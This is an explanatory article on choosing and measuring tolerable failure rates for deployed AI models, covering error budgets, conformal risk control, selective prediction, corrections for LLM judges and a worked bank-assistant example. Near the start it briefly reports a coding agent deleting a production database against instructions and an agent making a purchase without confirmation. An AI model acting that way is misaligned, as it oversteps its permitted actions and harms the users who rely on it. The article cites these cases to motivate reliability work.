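# Setting tolerable failure rates for deployed AI models with error budgets and conformal risk control

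## What error budgets, conformal risk control and selective prediction are

An error budget is the amount of failure a service may have in a given period before its operators must act. Engineers at Google developed the idea for websites and other online services. Conformal risk control is a statistical method that uses labelled examples to compute a cut-off on a model's outputs, so that the average failure rate stays at or below a number the user chose in advance. Selective prediction lets a model decline to answer when it seems likely to be wrong. The ideas come from different fields, but all three apply to deployed AI models, because these models will sometimes fail, and someone has to decide how often is acceptable and then show that the model stays within that limit.

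Strong models still fail at easy things. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find simple, arranged in families of four close variants. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but the same five averaged 85.8% when they had to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each. These figures are not error rates for everyday use, because the exam includes only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. They show that a model that can do a task may not do it every time.

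Failures do more harm when the model takes actions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and how OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The paper contrasts AI with older safety-critical fields, which set numerical limits on failure. For example, the US aviation regulator has a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

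### The error budget

Google's *Introduction* to site reliability engineering, its discipline for running large services, was written by the team's founder and presents the error budget as a way to settle a conflict between developers and operations staff. Developers wanted to launch features, while operations staff wanted to prevent outages, most of which follow from some change to the system. Operations added launch reviews, and developers relabelled their launches as minor updates to avoid them. The error budget replaced these tactics with a number that both sides accept beforehand.

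Two other quantities come first. A service level indicator (SLI) is the measured share of events that went well, and Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends computing it as good events divided by all events. A service level objective (SLO) is the target for that indicator over a stated period. The error budget is whatever the objective leaves over:

error budget = (1 − SLO) × number of events in the period

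The standard example is in Google's *Embracing Risk*. A system serves 2.5 million requests a day and aims to serve 99.99% of them without error. It can return up to 250 errors a day, or 0.01% of requests, and still meet that target.

Developers may release new versions while some of the error budget remains. Once they use it up, releases pause and the effort goes into testing and resilience. The monitoring system tracks how much has been used, so neither side assesses its own work. Google asks for a written policy that commits the organisation to these rules, and warns that without one the objective is just another reported number.

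Google considers 100% reliability the wrong target for nearly every service. The *Introduction* makes an exception for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. Users cannot tell 99.999% reliability from 100%, because their laptops, home networks and internet providers fail far more often than a 99.999% reliable service does. Each further step in reliability can cost a hundred times as much as the step before. Changes also cause roughly 70% of outages, so a team that was allowed no outages could not improve its service.

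Only some of this reasoning applies to AI. The argument that users won't notice rare failures is weak here, because dropped connections can hide a failed web request but not a wrong account balance, which reaches the user looking exactly like a right one. The arguments from cost and change hold up better. For example, the only way to guarantee that an assistant never issues a mistaken refund is to have it issue no refunds. The case for tolerating some failures therefore has to rest on the assistant's value and the harm its mistakes do, which have to be assessed separately for each use.

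*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a "failure budget", the largest weighted number of failures allowed per 1,000 requests. The budget depends on the class of risk, and is 5 per 1,000 for customer-facing uses such as a service chatbot. The paper argues that a credit-decision pipeline and an internal search tool should not share a budget even if the same model runs both. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) applies budgets to the quality of an agent's decisions. An agent that has used up much of its budget loses some of its autonomy, whereas the penalty for Google's teams is losing the right to release new versions.

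### Losses, scores and thresholds

An error budget covers a whole day or month, so it doesn't help with a single answer that is about to go out. Conformal risk control is used for that. In *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues built the method on conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators had been developing since the late 1990s.

The method starts from a loss, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how badly one case went. The loss is often 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, but it can take values in between. In the paper's medical example, it is the fraction of the diseased area that the model missed.

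Each output also needs a risk score, a number that is available before release and is higher when failure is more likely. The score might come from the model's own probabilities or from a second model that checks the first. The system releases outputs that score at or below a threshold, written λ, and withholds the rest. Lowering λ releases fewer outputs, so it cannot increase the number of failures released.

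To find the right threshold, the method needs a calibration set of labelled cases that nobody used to train or tune the model or its risk score. The separation matters because a score usually looks better on the cases it was fitted to than on new ones.

Suppose reviewers have labelled 1,000 answers and the tolerance, written α, is 2%. A naive rule would take the highest threshold that lets through at most 20 of the known failures. Conformal risk control allows at most 19, to account for the next case, whose outcome is unknown. With this correction, the expected loss on the next case is at most α, provided that one assumption holds.

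### Exchangeability

The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the next case are exchangeable. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a sequence as exchangeable if it is equally likely to appear in any order, which means that shuffling the cases leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. The next case is then in effect one more draw from the same pile, so what held on average for the pile holds for it too. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad or the score separates failures poorly, but the method then withholds more.

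Suppose a team shuffles all the customer-service tickets from one month, labels the first 1,000 and treats the rest as future tickets. Exchangeability holds because the shuffle made every order equally likely.

If a team labels 1,000 tickets from before a model change and applies the resulting threshold to tickets from after it, exchangeability fails. The new model writes different answers, and a score of 0.3 may no longer mean what it did, so the old and new tickets are not interchangeable. The calculation still returns a threshold, without any warning that the assumption has failed.

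Most deployments fall between these cases. For example, a team might set a threshold using labeled tickets from March and apply it in April, without randomly mixing tickets from the two months. The guarantee is then only as reliable as the team's assumption that April's customers will ask similar questions in similar ways.

### Selective prediction

Selective prediction handles outputs above the threshold by pairing the model with a selector, a rule that decides whether to answer each query or abstain. The selector usually compares an uncertainty score with a cut-off (*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, 2026). Coverage is the share of queries answered, and reducing it can lower the error rate among those answers. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1970, which weighed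 the penalty for a mistake against the penalty for refusing to classify. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep neural networks, using the network's highest class probability as a measure of confidence (*Knowing When to Quit*, 2026). In a deployed assistant, abstaining can mean handing the query to an employee or asking the customer for more detail.

A good uncertainty score does not guarantee an error rate by itself, so someone still has to calibrate the cut-off for accepting answers. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) stress in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* that even a reliable ranking of answers from safest to riskiest does not determine the error rate among the accepted ones. Marginal risk divides the number of failures by all cases, and selective risk divides it by only the answered ones. The 2% in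 the example above is a marginal risk.

### A guarantee on average, or for this calibration set

The guarantee of conformal risk control applies to an average over both the next case and all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. A team that calibrates once has only one of those sets, and if it is an unlucky one, the team's actual risk may exceed the target.

In the original experiments, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a tolerance of 10% for missed areas in images of gut polyps. They calibrated on 1,000 images, tested on 781 others, and repeated this over 1,000 random splits of the data. The average loss was 9.87%, within the tolerance, but the standard deviation across splits was 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%. Part of that spread comes from the limited number of test images, and part comes from which images happened to be used for calibration.

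For yes-or-no losses and independent cases with no tied scores, the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows that the long-run success rate varies across calibration sets according to a Beta distribution, a standard bell-like curve for quantities between 0 and 1. With 1,000 calibration cases and a tolerance of 2%, the true failure rate averages 2% with a standard deviation of about 0.44 percentage points. A little under half of calibration sets would leave the team with a failure rate above 2%, and it would stay above 2% until somebody recalibrated.

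A stricter guarantee specifies a confidence level, such as 95%. For at least 95% of the calibration sets the procedure might have received, the threshold it selects must keep the true failure rate within the tolerance. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses this kind of guarantee. Its method estimates the error rate among accepted answers at each candidate threshold and adds a margin for sampling error. It then selects the largest threshold for which the total is within the tolerance. The margin usually lowers the threshold, so the model declines more queries.

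The confidence level in a guarantee can apply to something other than the error rate. In Wang and colleagues' guarantee, it applies to an earlier step in their procedure, and the guaranteed error rate is still an average over final calibration sets. They say explicitly that the guarantee does not cover each individual threshold.

### How the tools fit together

An error budget sets a target and a consequence for missing it, but does not determine which outputs to release. Conformal risk control converts a tolerated level of risk into a threshold for releasing outputs, but does not specify how to handle the outputs it holds back or what a team should do after a month with too many errors. Selective prediction lets a model abstain on doubtful cases so that they can be handled another way.

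Researchers have already begun to mix the vocabularies of error budgets and conformal risk control. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) introduces a "Conformal Agent Risk Budget", which keeps a running record of the harm an agent has done and uses conformal risk control to calibrate when to stop the agent. The guarantee limits the expected loss in a single episode of the agent's work, so this budget is closer to a tolerance than to a monthly allowance in Google's sense.

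None of these tools determines what the target should be. In conformal risk control, the user supplies α, and the mathematics works equally well for 0.1% and 40%. The *Introduction* calls the choice of target "a product question" and not a technical one. A threshold can therefore be statistically sound and still indefensible if nobody can justify the target used to set it.

In a hypothetical example, a bank runs an assistant that answers general questions, answers questions about a customer's own account, and issues refunds. An answer fails if it contains an unsupported claim, which is a statement that the designated evidence does not back. A refund fails if it is an unsafe action, which is one that breaks a rule written in advance or goes against the customer's intent. The bank groups uses whose failures do similar harm into three tiers and gives each tier its own tolerance for failure.

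| Tier (invented example) | Volume per month | Tolerance (α) | Objective (SLO) | Monthly error budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General answers | 30,000 | 5% | 95% | 1,500 failures |
| Answers about the customer's own account | 20,000 | 2% | 98% | 400 failures |
| Refunds | 4,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 4 failures |

Separate budgets matter because the tiers' volumes are so uneven. A pooled budget would allow 1,904 failures. A hundred bad refunds would use about 5% of that, and hardly anyone would notice, even though a hundred is 25 times the refund budget of four.

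The bank can meet its failure tolerance and still exceed its monthly budget by chance. If every refund independently had exactly a 0.1% chance of failing, the bank would see more than the four failures its budget allows in about 37% of months. General answers failing at exactly 5% would exceed their budget of 1,500 more often, in about 49% of months, but typically by only a few dozen. An ordinary bad month for refunds would have six failures, which is 50% over budget. The bank has to either keep the refund failure rate well below 0.1% or accept that chance alone will sometimes push refunds over budget.

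## Deciding what counts as a failure and how to count it

The bank can't apply its 2% tolerance for account answers until someone decides what counts as one failure and what to divide the failures by. These choices can change a reported rate more than tenfold without any change to the model. In *AgenticFinBench*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) ran 18 agents on 230 real financial requests and checked the factual claims in every response. The paper defines a hallucination as a claim that the agent's own evidence does not support and outside evidence contradicts. Depending on the agent, between 0.03% and 2.38% of claims were hallucinations, while between 0.9% and 47.0% of the same responses contained at least one.

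### Choosing the unit and the denominator

The bank in the invented example could count failures in at least six ways.

| Unit | One failure (invented example) | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | An unsupported statement in an answer | All statements in all answers |
| Answer | An answer with at least one unsupported statement | All answers |
| Tool-call argument | A wrong amount or account number in a refund request | All arguments sent |
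| Action | An executed refund that breaks a rule or goes against the customer's intent | All executed refunds |
| Whole task | A customer's problem handled wrongly overall | All problems brought to the assistant |
| User | A customer who met at least one failure that month | All customers who used the assistant |

Error rates per claim help engineers trace errors, but customers receive whole answers. Small error rates also add up across arguments, the values a model fills in when it operates other software. If a refund request has four arguments and each is independently wrong 0.025% of the time, about 0.1% of requests contain a mistake, which is the entire refund tolerance. A wrong argument doesn't always lead to an unsafe action, since a later check may block a refund to the wrong account. A refund may also break the bank's rules even when every argument is filled in as intended.

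Failure rates are higher when counted over larger units, such as tasks instead of single actions. A task can involve many actions, so a limit on harm per action does not limit harm per task. A customer who asks two account questions a month gets 24 answers a year, and if each answer has an independent 2% chance of being bad, that customer has a 38% chance of getting at least one bad answer that year.

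The type of material sometimes limits which unit can be counted. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, counts claims in most subjects but whole responses in programming, because a function that looks invented may be defined elsewhere in the context. In the other subjects it samples five claims per response, which keeps wordy and terse models comparable. This sample can't give an answer-level failure rate, however, because if one claim in a twenty-claim answer is bad, a random check of five will miss it three times out of four.

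A failure rate needs a rule for whether the denominator includes cases the assistant declined. If the bank's customers ask 25,000 account questions and the assistant passes 5,000 of them to staff, 400 failures are 2% of the answers given but 1.6% of the questions asked. A refusal may also be a failure, and Kelly and colleagues count it as one because their questions are harmless. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of tries, which lowered the share of question families it got entirely right from 67.4% to 63.0%.

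The measured failure rate also depends on which cases are sampled. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) measures factual errors on conversations that users had flagged for such errors, and warns that these are not representative of ordinary traffic. It also uses roughly representative traffic to estimate that 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would violate the harassment policy. A team can measure how much of its error budget it is using only with a rate based on representative traffic, like the harassment estimate.

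For the bank, the sensible units are the answer and the executed refund, because those are what reach the customer.

### From claims to answers

Suppose an answer contains ten claims, each unsupported 1% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that at least one claim is unsupported is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^10 ≈ 9.6%

Working backwards, the bank could meet its 2% tolerance with ten-claim answers only if about 0.2% of claims or fewer were unsupported.

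Errors within an answer often share a cause, such as retrieval of the wrong document, so they tend to cluster in fewer answers than they would if they were independent. Suppose each answer makes ten claims, 90% of answers are clean, and in the other 10% each claim has a 10% chance of being unsupported. Overall, 1% of claims are still unsupported, but only 6.5% of answers contain an error. If all the errors fell in 2% of answers, with half the claims in those answers unsupported, only about 2% of answers would contain an error. With 1% of claims unsupported, the share of ten-claim answers containing an error can range from 1%, if every claim in those answers is unsupported, to 10%, if no answer has more than one error. A team that wants to know this share therefore has to count the answers that contain errors, because it can't be calculated from the claim rate alone.

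The agents in *AgenticFinBench* show the same pattern. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, run with a software framework called Pi, averaged 127 claims per response and hallucinated 0.62% of them. If the errors were independent, about 55% of responses would have contained at least one, but the audit found hallucinations in 41.7%. Clustering probably explains part of the gap, and variation in response length explains some of it. Another agent, DuMate, hallucinated 2.38% of its claims, nearly four times the rate of DeepSeek's agent, but it wrote only 39 claims per response and the two tied at 41.7% of responses.

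A yes-or-no loss for each answer treats one error and several errors alike. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems that answer legal questions from retrieved texts. One of the best had errors in 1.5% of its claims and 20.1% of its answers on European data protection law. Of its 30 flawed answers, half had a single bad claim and one had five. A loss that can take values between 0 and 1 could distinguish these answers.

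Some published rates count only serious errors. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of models from 2025, shows that 4.5% of claims from the reasoning version of GPT-5 are incorrect, and that each response contains an average of 7.2 correct claims. If errors were independent, about 29% of responses would contain one. The chart's figure is 4.8%, but it counts only responses with a "major" incorrect claim. Errors clustering in the same responses may account for some of the difference, but the restriction to major errors probably explains much of it. A team that sets its tolerance this way has to write down which errors are major before it starts counting.

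### Unsupported claims and false claims

Support and truth need separate labeling rules because a claim can have either one without the other. The rules here largely follow the audit in *AgenticFinBench*.

To decide whether a claim is unsupported, the reviewer compares it only with the designated evidence. The evidence must support the whole claim, including its numbers, dates and qualifiers. A calculation from figures in the evidence counts as support, but the reviewer's own knowledge and the model's reasoning do not. In one borderline case, GPT-6 Astra explained that the cost of capital includes both the interest lenders charge and the return investors demand. The explanation was correct, but nothing the agent had retrieved defined the term, so the claim was unsupported.

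The reviewer may look anywhere for evidence, but can mark a claim false only if reliable evidence for the same period contradicts it. Otherwise the claim is at worst unverified. In another borderline case, an agent wrote that inflation averaged roughly 3% a year from 1915 to 1970. The claim was supported, because the reading notes the agent had retrieved gave that figure, but it was also false, because the book they summarised put the average at about 2.5%.

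The choice of label can matter more than the choice of unit. When GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex software, 0.03% of its claims were hallucinations by the paper's definition, but about 16% lacked support in the evidence it had gathered, although most of those unsupported claims were true.

Das and colleagues also report a strict measure that is meant to count only contradicted claims. For one system, the share of failing answers on data protection law was 36.2% on the broad measure and 5.3% on the strict one. But on French-language civil law questions, another system scored 8.3% on the broad measure and 16.6% on the strict one. The strict rate could not be higher if it counted a subset of the same errors, so the gap between the two measures is not a reliable estimate of how many unsupported claims are harmless.

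The bank should count unsupported claims against its error budget, because reviewers can check claims against the account records in the log. It should track false claims separately, since an out-of-date record can fully support a wrong answer. The designated evidence should also include a glossary and the bank's published terms. Otherwise, harmless definitions will count as unsupported and use up the budget.

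### Labels from people and from model judges

Expert reviewers are the usual standard, but they sometimes disagree. For *AgenticFinBench*, two senior financial experts labelled each sampled claim and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed 93% of the time on whether a claim had support and 90% on whether it was true.

Most teams can't afford expert review of 20,000 answers a month, so they use a judge, usually another language model instructed to grade outputs. *What if your agent's hallucinations had a budget?*, by Grafana Labs, which sells monitoring software, says a judge can score a conversation, a message or a single tool call. It recommends setting a separate budget for each behaviour rather than relying on one blended score, and using plain pattern-matching where that is enough, such as for detecting leaked passwords and keys.

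The judge in *AgenticFinBench* matched the experts' settled labels about 92% of the time, roughly as often as the experts matched each other. But agreement is a poor measure of a judge when failures are rare. If 2% of answers fail, a judge that passes every answer agrees with a perfect reviewer 98% of the time.

When failures are rare, false alarms can also outnumber real ones. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audited 606 cases in which an automatic checker had rejected a claim. Only 284 were true hallucinations. In 235 the checker was wrong, and in 50 the claim was correct according to an outside source. The other 37 followed a different version of the guidelines, which is a good reason to specify the version of the designated evidence as well as its contents.

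### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of true failures that it flags, and specificity is the share of good answers that it passes. Suppose 2% of the bank's account answers truly fail and the judge has 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity. It flags 80% of the failures and 3% of the good answers:

reported rate = 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98 = 0.0160 + 0.0294 = 4.54%

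The judge flags 908 of 20,000 answers. The bank would conclude that it had used more than twice its error budget of 400, when exactly 400 answers were failures.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Write θ for the true failure rate, p for the reported rate, and Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity. Then

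p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ) = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × θ

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1) = (0.0454 − 0.03) / 0.77 = 2%

The correction works only if Se + Sp is above 1, meaning that the judge flags bad answers more often than good ones.

The bank has to estimate the judge's error rates from labelled answers, which adds uncertainty. If it knew them exactly, 20,000 judged answers would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6% to 2.4%. If it instead estimated sensitivity from 100 known failures and specificity from 500 known good answers, the formula that Lee and colleagues recommend would give an interval of 0% to 3.8%. Judging more answers would hardly narrow this interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate. With 5,000 known good answers instead of 500, it would shrink to about 1.3% to 2.8%. Lee and colleagues propose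 labelling a small pilot set first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels between good and bad answers.

This judge is nearly useless for measuring the failure rate on refunds. If the true rate were 0.1%, it would flag about 123 of the 4,000 refunds, but only three of those would be real failures. Staff could review all 123, but they would still miss the failures the judge passed.

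The judge's error rates may also change when the bank changes its assistant, because a new model makes different mistakes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against using the same judge error rates for different models by default. It asks evaluators to report whether they corrected their figures, how they measured the judge's errors, and which sources of randomness their intervals cover.

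### Combining a few human labels with many judge labels

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's failure rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity. The judge grades every case, and people grade a random sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimate as the judge's failure rate on all cases minus its average error on the human-labelled sample.

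Suppose people label 600 random account answers and find 12 failures, while the judge flags 27 of the same 600. The judge overcounts by 15 in 600, or 2.5 percentage points. Subtracting that from its overall rate of 4.54% gives an estimated failure rate of 2.04%.

This estimate is unbiased, but it can be less precise than one that ignores the judge. With these numbers, its 95% margin is about ±1.5 points, whereas the 600 human labels alone would give about ±1.1. The judge raises so many false alarms relative to real failures that including its verdicts makes the estimate noisier.

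*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that gives the judge an adjustable weight, w:

estimate = w × (judge's rate on unlabelled answers) + average of (human label − w × judge label) on labelled answers

A weight of 1 gives essentially the estimate above, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. With the right weight, the variance is no larger than with human labels alone. For the bank, that weight is about 0.34, which brings the margin just under ±1 point, as if people had labelled about 810 answers instead of 600. This gain is useful but modest, and it would be larger if the judge raised fewer false alarms.

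The human-labelled sample has to resemble the answers whose failure rate the bank wants to know. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can become biased when the sample differs from those answers, while the Rogan–Gladen correction can still work, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

### What a single average hides

Even a correctly measured average may not show whether a model fails on the same cases each time or at random. Kelly and colleagues found that success rates fell from 96–98% on a single try to about 86% when all 16 tries at a question family had to succeed. The size of that drop depends on how often the same cases fail repeatedly. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on 97.8% of single tries. If its failures had been independent, it would have passed all 16 tries only 70% of the time. It actually passed all 16 tries 92.4% of the time, because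 it tended to fail the same questions repeatedly.

GPT-6.2 Sol's single-try score of 97.3% was almost the same as Astra's, but its failures were less consistent across tries. Sol got 98.4% of questions right at least once in four tries and 95.8% right all four times, compared with 97.9% and 97.5% for Astra. Running a query twice and comparing the answers would therefore catch more of Sol's failures than Astra's.

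Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton studied this variation in agents. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and simulated airline customer service, running each task five times. They dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks because of errors such as wrong answer keys, so human-made labels need checking too. Their twelve metrics cover consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, how well an agent's confidence predicts its success, and safety.

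One consistency metric scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and averages the scores over tasks. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. An agent that succeeds in 80% of runs on every task scores only 0.36, although its average success rate is the same. Staff could learn which tasks the first agent fails and stop giving it those, but this wouldn't help with the second agent, which can fail on any task. Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all 15 models they tested, and only small gains in overall reliability over 24 months. Rewording an instruction often hurt performance more than a simulated technical fault did.

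An average also hides how much harm each failure does. The study weights rule violations at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity, and multiplies the violation rate by the average weight. This helps, but an agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks still gets the same score as one with high-severity violations in 1%. The researchers also keep safety out of their overall reliability score because good results elsewhere could hide rare but catastrophic harm.

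In the airline tests, wrong charges and refunds were the most common type of violation. The bank's budget of four refund failures has no severity weights, so a small overpayment and a large refund to a stranger each use a quarter of it, unless the bank puts large refunds in a separate tier.

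## Choosing a tolerable failure rate for each use case

Conformal risk control requires someone to choose the tolerance, α, before calibration begins. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) compared the EU AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST and the Council of Europe's AI convention, and found that none of them states an acceptable level of risk as a number. The paper treats the choice as a value judgement that engineering alone can't settle. The bank could justify its 2% by weighing costs against benefits, by comparing the assistant with the staff it replaces, by capping the total harm it will accept, or by agreeing the rate with the customers who bear the risk.

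### Weighing costs against benefits

Google sets its reliability targets largely by asking what level of service users expect, whether the service brings in revenue, whether it is free or paid, what competitors offer, and whether it serves consumers or businesses. Its engineers also ask whether different types of failure have different effects. A typical service in Google's suite of business tools might have a quarterly availability target of 99.9%, because an outage also stops work at the companies that depend on it. Google gave YouTube a lower target after acquiring it in 2006, because the site was still changing quickly and new features mattered more than availability.

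The arithmetic is simple when a failure costs only lost revenue. In Google's example, a service earns $1 million and every request is worth the same. Raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99%, one more "nine", rescues 0.09% of requests:

$1,000,000 × 0.0009 = $900

The improvement is worth making if it costs less than $900.

Under this approach, a team compares the value of each improvement with its cost, so it doesn't pay for reliability that benefits nobody. But the team can underestimate the harm a failure does. In Google's example, a failed request loses only the revenue it would have earned. A wrong account balance can leave a customer with an overdraft fee and an hour on the phone, and the bank loses no revenue from either. If the bank counts only its own losses, it will tolerate too many failures.

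### Comparing with what the assistant replaces

An existing failure rate is a natural benchmark because people already tolerate it. For services whose failures are hard to price, Google suggests using internet providers' error rate, which it measured at between 0.01% and 1%. Users won't mistake a wrong answer for a poor connection, so a better benchmark for the bank's assistant is the error rate of the staff who did the work before.

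The comparison is fair only if the same reviewers judge both, using the same definition of failure and without knowing who wrote which answer. Even then, the assistant can do more harm at the same failure rate. Employees mostly make separate mistakes, while an assistant can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks a particular question until somebody fixes it. An assistant that answers instantly may also attract more questions, and so produce more failures. If the staff were poorly trained, matching their failure rate is a low standard. The staff rate is therefore more useful as the maximum tolerable rate than as the target.

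### Capping the expected harm

A cap starts from the total harm that the organisation will accept over a period:

expected harm = failure rate × volume × average harm per failure

Once the bank has fixed the cap on harm, it can calculate the tolerable failure rate, which halves when volume doubles. Keeping a rate copied from staff would allow twice the harm at the doubled volume.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, show why total exposure needs its own limit. They simulated 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, at a company with a daily exposure limit of $250,000. When a price alert prompted many agents to buy at once, every order passed its own check, but the company's exposure averaged 2.4 times its limit. With 1,000 agents, it reached 48 times the limit. Every run stayed within the limit when the system kept a running total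 across all agents and blocked any order that would push the total over. For each order, the system added a cautious estimate of the loss that would remain after any recovery, rather than the order's full value.

The method depends on those estimates. In the same simulations, losses could still exceed the limit when the system misclassified orders or when losses it had treated as independent happened together. A cap also requires a common unit of harm, and a leaked address and a late refund are hard to put on one scale. One loss of $1 million and a million losses of $1 add the same amount to the expected loss, although the first could ruin somebody.

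### Agreeing the rate with those who bear the risk

The organisation that profits from a system need not be the one that sets its failure tolerance. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives the example of aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), rather than individual companies, sets the limit on catastrophic failures. The limit is one such failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single plane. The paper advises AI developers to consult the public when they set their own tolerances. Levy and Perl want the rate to be public before deployment and the process for setting it to be defensible to the people the system affects.

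Contracts can compensate some customers for failures. Google's business customers, for example, may have a contract that penalises Google for missing its promised availability. A retail customer who clicks through a bank's terms has agreed to far less.

Agreement is the only one of these methods that gives the people at risk a say. But it is slow, customers may not know whether 2% is high, and some of the people at risk may not be customers. The bank could still show a customer panel its proposed rates, what each failure would look like and how it would put things right, and let the panel attach conditions.

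### Grading tolerances by severity

Two faults can affect the same number of requests but cause very different amounts of harm. Google gives the example of an application for managing contacts. If profile pictures sometimes fail to load, users have a poor experience and engineers should fix the problem quickly. If the application shows one user's private contacts to another, Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down while engineers investigate.

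In civil aviation, the FAA's 2024 guidance on aircraft system safety, *AC 25.1309-1B*, sorts failure conditions by their effects and sets a limit for each class.

| Severity | Effect on passengers | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
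| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) |

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safeguards rather than accidents. A safeguard might be a valve that shuts off gas when the pressure gets too high. Its safety integrity level (SIL) limits the probability that it fails when it is needed. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (The 61508 Association, 2024) gives the probability range for each level.

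| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* explains that safety functions that run continuously have a separate scale, measured in failures per hour. The percentages in the table are therefore not error rates for a system's ordinary output.

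Developers of language models can work in the same order, classifying the harm first and then setting the rate, with wide gaps between the rates for different classes. They can also rate a safeguard, whether a human reviewer or an automatic checker, by how often it fails when needed. The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable, and it counts several failures as one unless they can be shown to be independent. By that standard, two checks by the same language model would probably count as one safeguard.

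The rates themselves don't carry over, because a flight hour isn't comparable to an answer and a language model's mistakes are more like design errors than failures from worn-out parts. For design errors in complex systems, where exhaustive testing may be impossible, the FAA relies on disciplined development and checking, with more rigour where the possible harm is greater. Even where it uses probabilities, it says they should supplement engineering judgement. Low failure rates are also hard to verify, since showing that a rate is below even 0.1% takes thousands of labelled cases.

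### Deriving the bank's three tolerances

The bank in the invented example can combine these methods. Suppose each case the assistant handles saves *s* dollars compared with using staff, and each failure does *h* dollars of harm to the customer and the bank together. The assistant breaks even at a failure rate of

r = s / h

At that rate the harm cancels the whole benefit, so the bank accepts at most half that rate. It also requires the assistant to fail no more often than bank staff, and caps expected losses from mistaken refunds at $2,000 a month. If a mistaken refund costs $500 on average, this cap allows four failures in 4,000 refunds, or 0.1%. In each tier, the bank adopts the lowest of these limits.

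| Tier (all figures invented) | Saving per case | Harm per failure | Half of break-even rate | Staff failure rate | Harm cap | Tolerance (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General answers | $2 | $20 | 5% | 6% | None | 5% |
| Answers about the customer's own account | $4 | $80 | 2.5% | 2% | None | 2% |
| Refunds | $5 | $500 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Costs and benefits set the tolerance for general answers, the staff rate sets it for account answers, and the cap sets it for refunds. Having several limits gives some protection against a bad estimate. Suppose $50 of the $80 harm from a wrong account answer falls on the customer, and the bank leaves that $50 out of its estimate. Half of the break-even rate would then rise from 2.5% to 6.7%, but the staff rate would still keep the tolerance at 2%.

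The choice of half is a judgement, and a customer panel might ask for a quarter. Even if the bank passes all the limits, it may still reasonably be able to do better. Cutting failures in account answers from 2% to 1% would prevent 200 failures a month and avoid $16,000 of harm. If the bank could do that for less than $16,000, tolerating 2% would be too lax by its own cost estimates.

### What moves a use into another tier

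The harm a failure does depends partly on whether anyone can undo it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully reversing an agent's action. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, the person or organisation the agent acts for must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A refund to an account at another bank fails the second condition because reversing it requires that bank's cooperation. An answer that discloses private information fails the third, even if the message is deleted afterwards.

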